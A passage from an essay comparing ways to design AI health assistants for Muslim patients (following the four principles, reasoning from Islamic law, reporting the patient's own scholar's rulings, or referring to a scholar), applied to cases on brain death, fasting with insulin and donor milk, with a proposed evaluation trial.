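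In *Assisting, Replicating, or Autonomously Acting?*, Padela, Hayek and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for deciding how to design and introduce AI tools, based on the role each tool plays in care. In their view, the most controversial tools are those that deal entirely with patients and work in parallel with doctors, or that act autonomously in treatment or decisions, because they risk making healthcare less human-centric.

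The framework covers healthcare AI in general, but it fits the daughter's case well. When the assistant explains the tests on her father's brain, it is helping with a doctor's work. If it tells her, with no doctor or scholar involved, that God permits her to agree, it has taken on a decisional role. The same model can do both in one conversation, so a hospital that approved it for the first task has not necessarily approved it for the second. The closer an assistant comes to a decisional role, the more it matters who chose its values.

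### People whom a national default would fail

Ghaly and colleagues write mainly about the Gulf and other Arab and Muslim societies, and they regard Islamic values as central to moral life there. That is true of the societies, but individual patients may not share those values. A Christian nurse from Manila who falls ill in Riyadh has no reason to want a fatwa about her chemotherapy. If the hospital's assistant told her that refusing urgent treatment was a sin, it would be applying a law she doesn't accept.

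The problem is less visible for a Muslim whose branch of Islam differs from the state's, because the answer seems meant for her. A Sunni woman in Iran might ask whether she may use a donor egg and be told that Khamenei permitted it. This would be accurate and the clinic would be acting lawfully, but most Sunni jurists forbid using donor eggs. Similarly, a Shia patient in a Sunni state could receive the state council's ruling on brain death when he wanted his marja's.

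Secular Muslims may not want a religious ruling, and they can ask for one if they do. A man called Muhammad who hasn't prayed in twenty years may ask about a pig-valve replacement only to find out how long the valve will last. If the assistant volunteered that Islamic law permits the valve under the rule of necessity, it would imply that he needed an excuse.

Women whose relatives claim to decide for them need privacy as well as accurate information. A setting that records a woman's own wishes does little to protect her if her brother can read her conversations. Zaraket and Mougenot (2026), in *YAQIN*, describe a faith-aware mental health chatbot they designed with Muslim women in the United Kingdom. Research they review found that many Muslim women fear that disclosing personal struggles could harm their family's reputation, and that worries about confidentiality keep some away from care.

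The chatbot's design drew on interviews with seven Muslim women and seven mental health experts. Four women and one expert then evaluated it. The participants praised its ability to bridge cultural gaps, which suggests that some women would welcome such a tool, but the study is too small to show whether it would protect a woman from pressure at home. Neither framework gives a competent woman's relatives a veto over her non-urgent treatment. The assistant should therefore take instructions from the woman herself, preferably in an account that her family can't open, and treat a relative's report of her wishes as secondhand information rather than as her instruction.

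### Asking and inferring

An assistant cannot reliably work out a patient's religion from her country, language or name, even if doing so would avoid awkward questions. Arabic speakers in Beirut may be Sunni, Shia, Druze or Christian, and a Pakistani who writes in English may follow a Deobandi scholar or no scholar at all. According to research that Zaraket and Mougenot review, generic frameworks for cultural competence can hide differences within a group, and checklists can turn into stereotypes.

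In early research, telling a language model to attend to a user's cultural background made its replies seem more empathetic and appropriate. That is useful for tone, but it doesn't show that the model would identify the right school of Islamic law. A warm reply might also make a patient less likely to notice a wrong ruling.

The cost of a wrong guess is usually much higher than the cost of a question. Suppose an unnecessary question costs 1 and a wrong guess costs L, while the assistant has a chance p of guessing correctly. It should ask whenever

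(1 − p) × L > 1

If receiving the wrong authority's ruling is a hundred times as bad as answering an unnecessary question, the assistant should guess only when it is more than 99% sure. In a hospital where 90% of Arabic-speaking patients are Sunni, guessing "Sunni" for all of them would be ten times as bad on average as asking. These numbers are invented, but guessing would make sense only if the assistant were very confident or the mistake very minor.

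Asking about religion can be much riskier for some patients than for others. A Shia patient may not want a state hospital to record his sect, and where leaving Islam is a crime, a former Muslim can't safely answer honestly. The hospital should make the question optional and explain who will see the reply. Ghaly gives an Islamic reason to respect the limits patients place on their medical data, which he regards as something like a personal asset that they may donate as charity on conditions they set. A hospital that used a patient's religious details for a purpose she hadn't agreed to would be breaking her conditions.

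OpenAI's new rules support both inferring a user's values and asking about them. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. The new guidance on context tells the model to use past conversations and memories without overgeneralising from them, and to work the information in silently or naturally where possible. This suits a patient who has mentioned that she is vegetarian, but a Muslim patient could receive a Hanafi ruling with no sign that the assistant had guessed her school of law.

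But Mowshowitz also quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise considerations and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her choice as a choice she has made. This suggests that an assistant should use inferences about a patient's religion only to decide when to ask. If a patient has asked about prayer times and now asks about a feeding tube, the assistant could say that it can include religious rulings and ask whose she would like. It should offer the same choice to a patient named Maria who asks whether stopping a feeding tube is a sin.

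### Minimum protections

Some protections should perhaps hold whatever a ministry, hospital, clinician or relative instructs. Plausible ones are help in an emergency, true medical facts, and a competent adult's right to refuse treatment. A critic can object that these restate Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, since beneficence requires rescue, and respect for autonomy requires disclosure and allows refusal. If the protections override every fatwa, a hospital that says its assistant follows Islamic law has in fact ranked the four principles above that law. Defenders reply that Islamic law independently supports the protections. One test is whether a jurist who had never heard of Beauchamp and Childress would accept each of them.

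If a man with crushing chest pain asks whether his capsules contain pork gelatine, the assistant should tell him to call an ambulance before it discusses gelatine. This needs no theory of beneficence to justify it, because he would almost certainly accept emergency help. Life is one of the goods that Islamic law protects, necessity lifts prohibitions, and the international academy lets doctors operate without consent when there is no time to obtain it.

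Islam also strongly supports telling patients the medical facts truthfully. It forbids lying, and Alfahmi argues that a dying patient whose family deceives her can lose the chance to settle her debts and repent. Ghaly and colleagues describe the physician-patient relationship as a contract that requires clear communication. A mufti also needs accurate facts to rule on the actual case.

A developer should word the protection as a ban on stating medical falsehoods, which fits both frameworks. Requiring the assistant to always volunteer the prognosis fits neither very well, because the four principles let a patient decline the information, and Alfahmi lets doctors delay bad news for some patients who aren't close to death. The ban on falsehoods would still stop the assistant from telling the woman with colorectal cancer that she had an infection. Since a business could override the honesty default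 in OpenAI's 2025 rules, a hospital that wants this protection should write it into its own prompt and test it with requests from relatives.

The critic has a point about refusal. The academy's 1992 resolution and Ghaly and colleagues' account of the patient as trustee both give Islamic support to a competent adult's refusal of non-urgent treatment. But a trustee has duties to the owner, and the academy would override a woman who refuses an emergency caesarean. Jurists who consider treatment permissible but not obligatory might side with her. Protecting every refusal would therefore favour those jurists, and the four principles, over the academy.

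The conflict is smaller for an assistant that only gives information, because it doesn't operate on anybody. If the woman asks whether she may refuse, it can tell her what the law of her country allows, that she and the baby may die, that the academy regards refusal as a sin, and that some jurists don't consider treatment obligatory. All of this follows from the protection for true facts, if that covers law and rulings as well as medicine. On Ghaly and colleagues' account, she is the one accountable to God, and she can hardly be accountable for a choice that the hospital has hidden from her. This is a reply to a follower of the academy who might object that telling her about her legal right makes the sin easier.

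That solution doesn't work if the hospital also lets the assistant prepare consent forms or surgical orders. Once she has refused the caesarean, the assistant would either help override her by drafting the order or help her refuse by declining to draft it. The hospital would have to decide in advance which the assistant should do, and in most places the country's law will leave the hospital little choice.

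## The four approaches applied to three clinical cases

No published trial seems to compare the four approaches on the same cases, and a brief search of medical and AI papers in December 2026 found none. The comparison below is therefore original analysis with invented replies. It uses four hypothetical assistants that run on the same model and have the same medical knowledge. The principles assistant keeps the four principles, the reasoning assistant works out its own answer from Islamic law, the rulings assistant follows the patient's school or scholar, and the referring assistant sends the religious question to a scholar.

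Five tests apply to each reply. It should be medically safe and accurate about the rulings. Two people with the same facts and the same religious authority should get the same answer. The reply should still be useful when the family can't reach a scholar, and it should stay correct when a ruling changes.

### A father on a ventilator

The daughter asks whether her family may let the doctors stop her father's ventilator. The principles assistant would explain that the tests found no brain function, that he is legally dead, and that the ventilator can't help him recover. It would ask what he had wanted and whether the family needed time to gather or to see an imam.

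The reasoning assistant might say that some doubt remains about whether his soul has departed, so the family should regard him as alive. It could add that they may still agree to stop a treatment that can't benefit him.

The rulings assistant would say that both international academies let doctors stop a ventilator after brain death, although they disagree about whether the patient is already dead. It would add that some scholars forbid stopping the ventilator, and ask whether her father followed one of them.

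The referring assistant would explain the tests and offer to draft a message to her father's scholar. It would suggest asking the doctors to keep the ventilator running until the scholar replied.

These replies are about equally safe medically, because the ventilator can usually run for another day. They differ more in what the daughter learns. The principles assistant doesn't mislead her about Islamic law, but it gives her no useful information about it.

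The reasoning assistant's answer is the least stable. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* describes a rule of precaution, *ihtiyat*, which requires someone to exclude the possibility that the patient is alive, not just show that he is probably dead. An assistant that applied this rule strictly might forbid the family to agree, while one that accepted dominant probability would allow it. The daughter and her brother could describe the same tests in different words and get opposite answers.

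The rulings assistant works best when its collection of rulings is complete and it checks the conditions attached to each one. According to the same paper, Saudi Arabia's committee on brain death requires an EEG before doctors make the diagnosis, so in a Saudi hospital the assistant should ask whether the doctors have recorded one. The paper also reports that the Fiqh Council of North America accepted brain death in 2018, if doctors follow certain safeguards. A collection that stopped at the academies' rulings from the 1980s would omit this ruling, which a family in Chicago might well follow.

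### A man on insulin who intends to fast

A 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes injects insulin and lives alone. His doctor has advised him not to fast. On the evening before Ramadan, he tells the assistant that he will fast anyway.

The principles assistant would repeat the risk, ask why the fast matters to him and accept his decision. It would tell him to call his clinic about his doses that night, and explain how often to check his blood sugar and when to break the fast.

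The reasoning assistant would say that illness excuses him from fasting, that God intends ease for believers, and that he must not harm himself. It might classify his fast as prohibited or only discouraged, depending on how certain it considered the doctor's estimate of the risk.

The rulings assistant would say that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy forbids fasting for people who live alone and inject insulin, and considers it a sin. It would ask whether he follows the academy or another authority. The referring assistant would give him the same safety advice as the principles assistant and urge him to ask his imam before dawn.

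The greatest danger to this man is a wrong insulin dose, and any of the four assistants could suggest one. When Alomair and colleagues tested chatbots on such questions, 11% of the answers were harmful or contradicted the guideline. So the model's medical knowledge probably matters more to his safety than the ethics it follows.

The approach still matters if it makes the assistant end its answer before giving safety advice. If the assistant tells a man only that "fasting is forbidden to you" and he is determined to fast, he may take his usual dose without eating. The reasoning and rulings assistants should both add the advice on doses, blood sugar and breaking the fast. This doesn't conflict with the academy's position, which gives doctors no power to prevent the fast.

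He may answer that he has fasted for years without trouble. Alomair and colleagues cite a study of 131 people with diabetes who fasted, half of them at very high risk, in which nobody needed hospital treatment. This is only mildly reassuring, because when none of n people needs treatment, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Here that is 2.3%, or about twice that for the half at very high risk.

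The academy's ruling also depends on whether the man lives alone. If his son moved in for the month, that would change, although his medical history might still put him in a high-risk category. A rulings assistant that didn't ask about his living arrangements could report the academy's position correctly but misapply it to him.

### Donor milk after a revised fatwa

In early July 2024, a hospital in Karachi offers donor milk to the parents of a girl born at 29 weeks. Her mother is recovering from a caesarean in a distant village and can't send milk yet. The parents follow the seminary Darul Uloom Karachi, which approved the city's planned milk bank in December 2023 and revised its fatwa on June 16, 2024.

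The principles assistant would tell the baby's parents that donor milk may help protect her from necrotising enterocolitis, a life-threatening gut disease, and would leave the choice to them. GMJ News' *Donated breast milk cuts life-threatening gut disease in premature infants by 38%* (2026) reports an Australian study in which very premature babies who received donor milk had a 38% lower rate of the disease. If ten in a hundred such babies would otherwise get it, a reduction of that size would spare about four.

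The reasoning assistant might conclude that protecting the baby's life outweighs a risk to lineage that good records can control. It would allow the milk if both families learned each other's names. The rulings assistant would report that the seminary had revised its approval on June 16, give the new position, and offer to explain what other authorities had ruled. The referring assistant would help the parents contact the seminary and ask the doctors how to feed the baby in the meantime.

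These replies differ most in how the revision affects them. The principles assistant doesn't need to change its answer, but unless it mentions milk kinship, the parents may not know to keep the donor's name. The reasoning assistant would also give the same answer before and after June 16, which is a weakness here because the parents follow the seminary and its position has changed.

The rulings assistant answers correctly only if someone has updated its collection of rulings, and checking one website for new ones might not be enough. According to Aaj News' *First human milk bank suspended after Dar-ul-Uloom fatwa*, the institute that suspended the bank cited recent decrees from several prominent scholars and seminaries.

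The position changed again in September 2025. Dawn's *Milk bank project* (2025) reports that Pakistan's Council of Islamic Ideology endorsed milk banks in principle that month, but wanted the Sindh Assembly to first pass a law requiring traceable records, one donor for each baby, no buying or selling, and consent from fathers or guardians. The same parents could therefore have needed three different answers in January 2024, July 2024 and October 2025.

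Rulings that allow donor milk can set incompatible conditions. The Pakistani council forbids pooling, the mixing of milk from several women. Minnesota Milk Bank for Babies, in the United States, quotes a fatwa that treats pooling from three to five donors as a reason to allow the milk, because the baby is less likely to drink much from any one woman. *Fatwa on Milk Bank*, from Singapore's religious council, MUIS, recognises kinship only if the baby has fed until full at least five times and no doubt remains. A reasoning assistant that had learned from all three might tell parents in Karachi that pooled milk was the safer choice, even though their own council forbids it.

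Permission also doesn't guarantee that there will be milk. Hareem Sumbul Bari, a lactation consultant, told Dawn that pasteurisers are built for racks of bottles. Without pooling, a bank has to wait until one donor has given enough or run the machine half empty. An assistant should find out whether the hospital can supply the milk before it leads parents through a difficult religious decision.

### The replies compared

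| Approach | Medical safety | Accuracy about rulings | Consistency between users | No scholar available | A ruling changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the four principles | As good as the model's medicine | Few errors, but little information | High | Helps with the medicine only | Answer stays the same, but may miss a new duty |
| Reason from Islamic law | Good if practical advice follows the verdict | Weak: no jurist may hold the ruling it derives | Low, because wording can change the result | Gives an answer without authority | May contradict the new ruling |
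| Follow the patient's own school or scholar | Good if practical advice follows the ruling | High if the collection is complete and includes conditions | High among people who follow the same authority | Useful if the ruling is on file | Wrong until somebody updates the collection |
| Refer to a scholar | Good if medical help comes first | High, because it states no rulings | Depends on which scholar answers | Weak on the religious question | Good if the scholar knows of the change |

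The rulings assistant does well partly because jurists have already ruled on all three cases. The reasoning assistant would have more to offer on a question that no jurist has considered, such as whether a family may rely on a new machine's estimate that a patient is still aware. Even then, its answer would be most useful as a draft for a scholar.

The principles assistant also looks weaker here than it would in ordinary care, where few questions need a fatwa.

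### Combining the approaches

A developer can combine the approaches because their weaknesses mostly differ. The resulting assistant would give the medical facts first, starting with anything urgent. It would ask which authority the patient follows, then report that authority's ruling with its source, date and conditions. It would refer the patient to a scholar only for any religious judgement the ruling leaves open.

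For the parents in Karachi, it might say that the baby needs feeding now and that the doctors can advise on formula until her mother's milk arrives. It would report that the seminary revised its fatwa on June 16 and that the hospital last checked on July 1. If the parents wanted the donor milk, it would draft a question to the seminary, stating whether the milk came from one woman and whether the hospital had recorded her name.

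British parents already have a leaflet that does much of this without AI. The British Islamic Medical Association (BIMA) produced it with the Centre for Islam & Medicine and Imperial College London, and Shaykh Zubair Butt and milk-bank staff advised them. It covers Islamic views on donor milk, how milk banks process and track the milk, how to keep kinship traceable, and what parents may choose.

Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can ask about the family's situation, but a scholar can check a leaflet before any parent reads it. Elmahjub and colleagues report that scholars who permit limited use of language models insist on authentic sources and strict human oversight. In a combined assistant, a scholar could approve each stored ruling and its plain-language summary, but nobody could approve every reply in advance.

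The combination still fails in several ways. One is that reporting a ruling often involves applying it. If the assistant tells the man on insulin that the academy's prohibition covers him, it has decided that he meets the conditions, which is close to what a mufti does. If it only recites the conditions, he has to decide for himself, the night before the fast, whether he meets them.

Asking which scholar the patient follows doesn't always produce an answer. The baby follows none, and her mother and father may follow different ones. The Pakistani council asks for the father's or guardian's consent, while someone working from the four principles would give the mother an equal say. The combined assistant needs a rule for such a disagreement, and either choice favours one side.

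More steps also mean more chances for error. Suppose the assistant has a 95% chance of success at each of four steps: identifying the right authority, finding the current ruling, reporting all its conditions and matching them to the facts. If the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). That is below the illustrative 84% threshold for answering instead of referring, so a combined assistant might have to refer more often than you would expect from its score on any one step.

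Even the order of the reply can favour one side. If the assistant begins by stating as medical fact that "your father has died", it takes a position on brain death before it reports any ruling.

A complete reply may also be too long for a frightened relative. Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *SAHM*, a test of Arabic and Islamic finance, that human fatwas were most often about 50 words long and the models' answers about 300. Elbadry and colleagues suspect that the models produce longer answers when uncertain. A combined assistant would give longer answers by design, so it should probably answer in stages and stop when the family has what it needs.

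### An experiment to compare them

The closest published work seems to be *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, which compares GPT-4o's fatwas on yoga with those of Islamic institutions and scholars. It covers only one old model, doesn't address medicine, and doesn't compare ways of instructing an assistant.

A trial could give one current model the same medical sources with five different sets of instructions, one for each of the four approaches and one for the combination. Muftis answering the same questions by telephone would form a sixth group, because the argument for referral depends on their answers being better.

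Researchers could write 100 cases, half on questions that jurists dispute and half on settled ones, such as whether a patient may take a drug made from pigs when her life depends on it. The settled cases would show whether an assistant invents disagreement. Each case would have three versions, in which the patient follows one named authority, follows another or names none. With two wordings of each version, the assistant would give 600 replies under each set of instructions.

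If the replies were independent, about 320 per set would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 11% to 5%. Replies to versions of the same case aren't independent, so the researchers would need most of their margin above 320. They could also change some rulings partway through, for example by loading the Karachi seminary's 2023 fatwa first and its 2024 revision later, to see which assistants detected the change.

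Clinicians would look for specific harmful instructions instead of giving each reply a general safety score. Alomair and colleagues gave 91% of answers the top safety score, so some of the 11% that were harmful or contrary to the guideline must have received it too. Unlike their evaluator, the clinicians in a new trial shouldn't know which assistant wrote each reply, although they could sometimes guess.

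Jurists from the four Sunni schools and the Ja'fari school would each mark the replies that concern their own school. The jurists would first need to agree on vocabulary. Atif and colleagues point out that *wajib*, usually translated as "obligatory", has a specific meaning for Hanafis but means the same as *fard* in other schools, and that their own marking instructions didn't account for this. Patients and relatives would say what they understood, what they would do next and whether the reply had answered their question.

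Markers have to accept more than one ruling on disputed questions. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* left this problem to future work, suggesting that markers compare an answer with several references or treat a group of answers as equally correct. Similarly, in finance, Elbadry and colleagues set out the valid alternatives in the reference answer to each disputed question and let a model give any of them. They found that recognised schools reach materially different rulings on 289 of their 2,000 test questions (14.4%). The share ranged from 8% for questions on interest to 33% for Islamic bonds, though only six questions were on bonds.

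A language model marks each answer out of 10. It gives up to four points for the central ruling and its justification, two for conditions and exceptions, two for accuracy, and one each for clarity and directness. On a sample of 200 answers to open-ended questions from three parts of the test, its scores correlated at 0.92 with the average scores of two human experts.

Researchers would need to change this method before using it to compare the four approaches. The published marking instructions tell the model to compare each answer with the reference, but they don't tell it to accept other legitimate rulings. If the reference omits a valid position, an answer that gives it will probably lose marks. Such omissions are likely because eight of the 13 fatwa websites used as sources are Saudi.

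The instructions also class an answer as evasive if it avoids a clear ruling. An assistant that correctly referred the daughter to her father's scholar would lose most of the four points for the ruling and probably the two for conditions. A fair test has to credit a referral when the question calls for one and withhold credit when the assistant could have reported a published ruling.

Accepting any recognised ruling is right only when the patient hasn't named an authority. If she says she is Maliki and the assistant gives her a valid Hanafi ruling, it has failed her, but its answer could get full marks under Elbadry and colleagues' method. *IslamicMMLU* comes closer to testing for this error, because its 820 questions about a named school's ruling often use other schools' rulings as the wrong options. Researchers could count rulings from the wrong school separately from invented rulings,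 because the remedies differ.

For patients who name no authority, the researchers could use Wu and Bodhwani's two proposed fractions, coverage and validity. An assistant that reported four positions on a settled question would then score lower on validity, however well it explained them.

The researchers should decide before the trial which results would count against each approach:

- Keeping the four principles would look inadequate if patients often said that the reply hadn't answered their question, or chose something that their own authority forbids without realising it.
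- Reasoning from Islamic law would fail if rewording a question often reversed the ruling, or if jurists from every school regularly rejected the result.
- Following the patient's own school would fail if the assistant often gave another school's ruling, left out a decisive condition or kept reporting a ruling after its revision.
- Referral would look weak if muftis of the same school disagreed as often as the assistants did, or if families couldn't reach one before they had to decide.
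- The combination would fail if its replies were no more accurate than the rulings assistant's and patients understood them less well.

The supporters of each approach should help set the thresholds. A defender of the four principles might reasonably object to a trial that rewarded only religious detail, so half the cases could come from ordinary care, where nobody has asked a religious question. Offering fatwas to patients who asked only about side effects would count against the other assistants.

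Written cases can't show what people do after the conversation. A hospital could follow the trial with a small study of parents deciding about donor milk, giving some the combined assistant and others a leaflet like BIMA's. A month later, researchers could ask both groups what the ruling was, whether they had recorded the donor's name, and whether they had made the choice they wanted.
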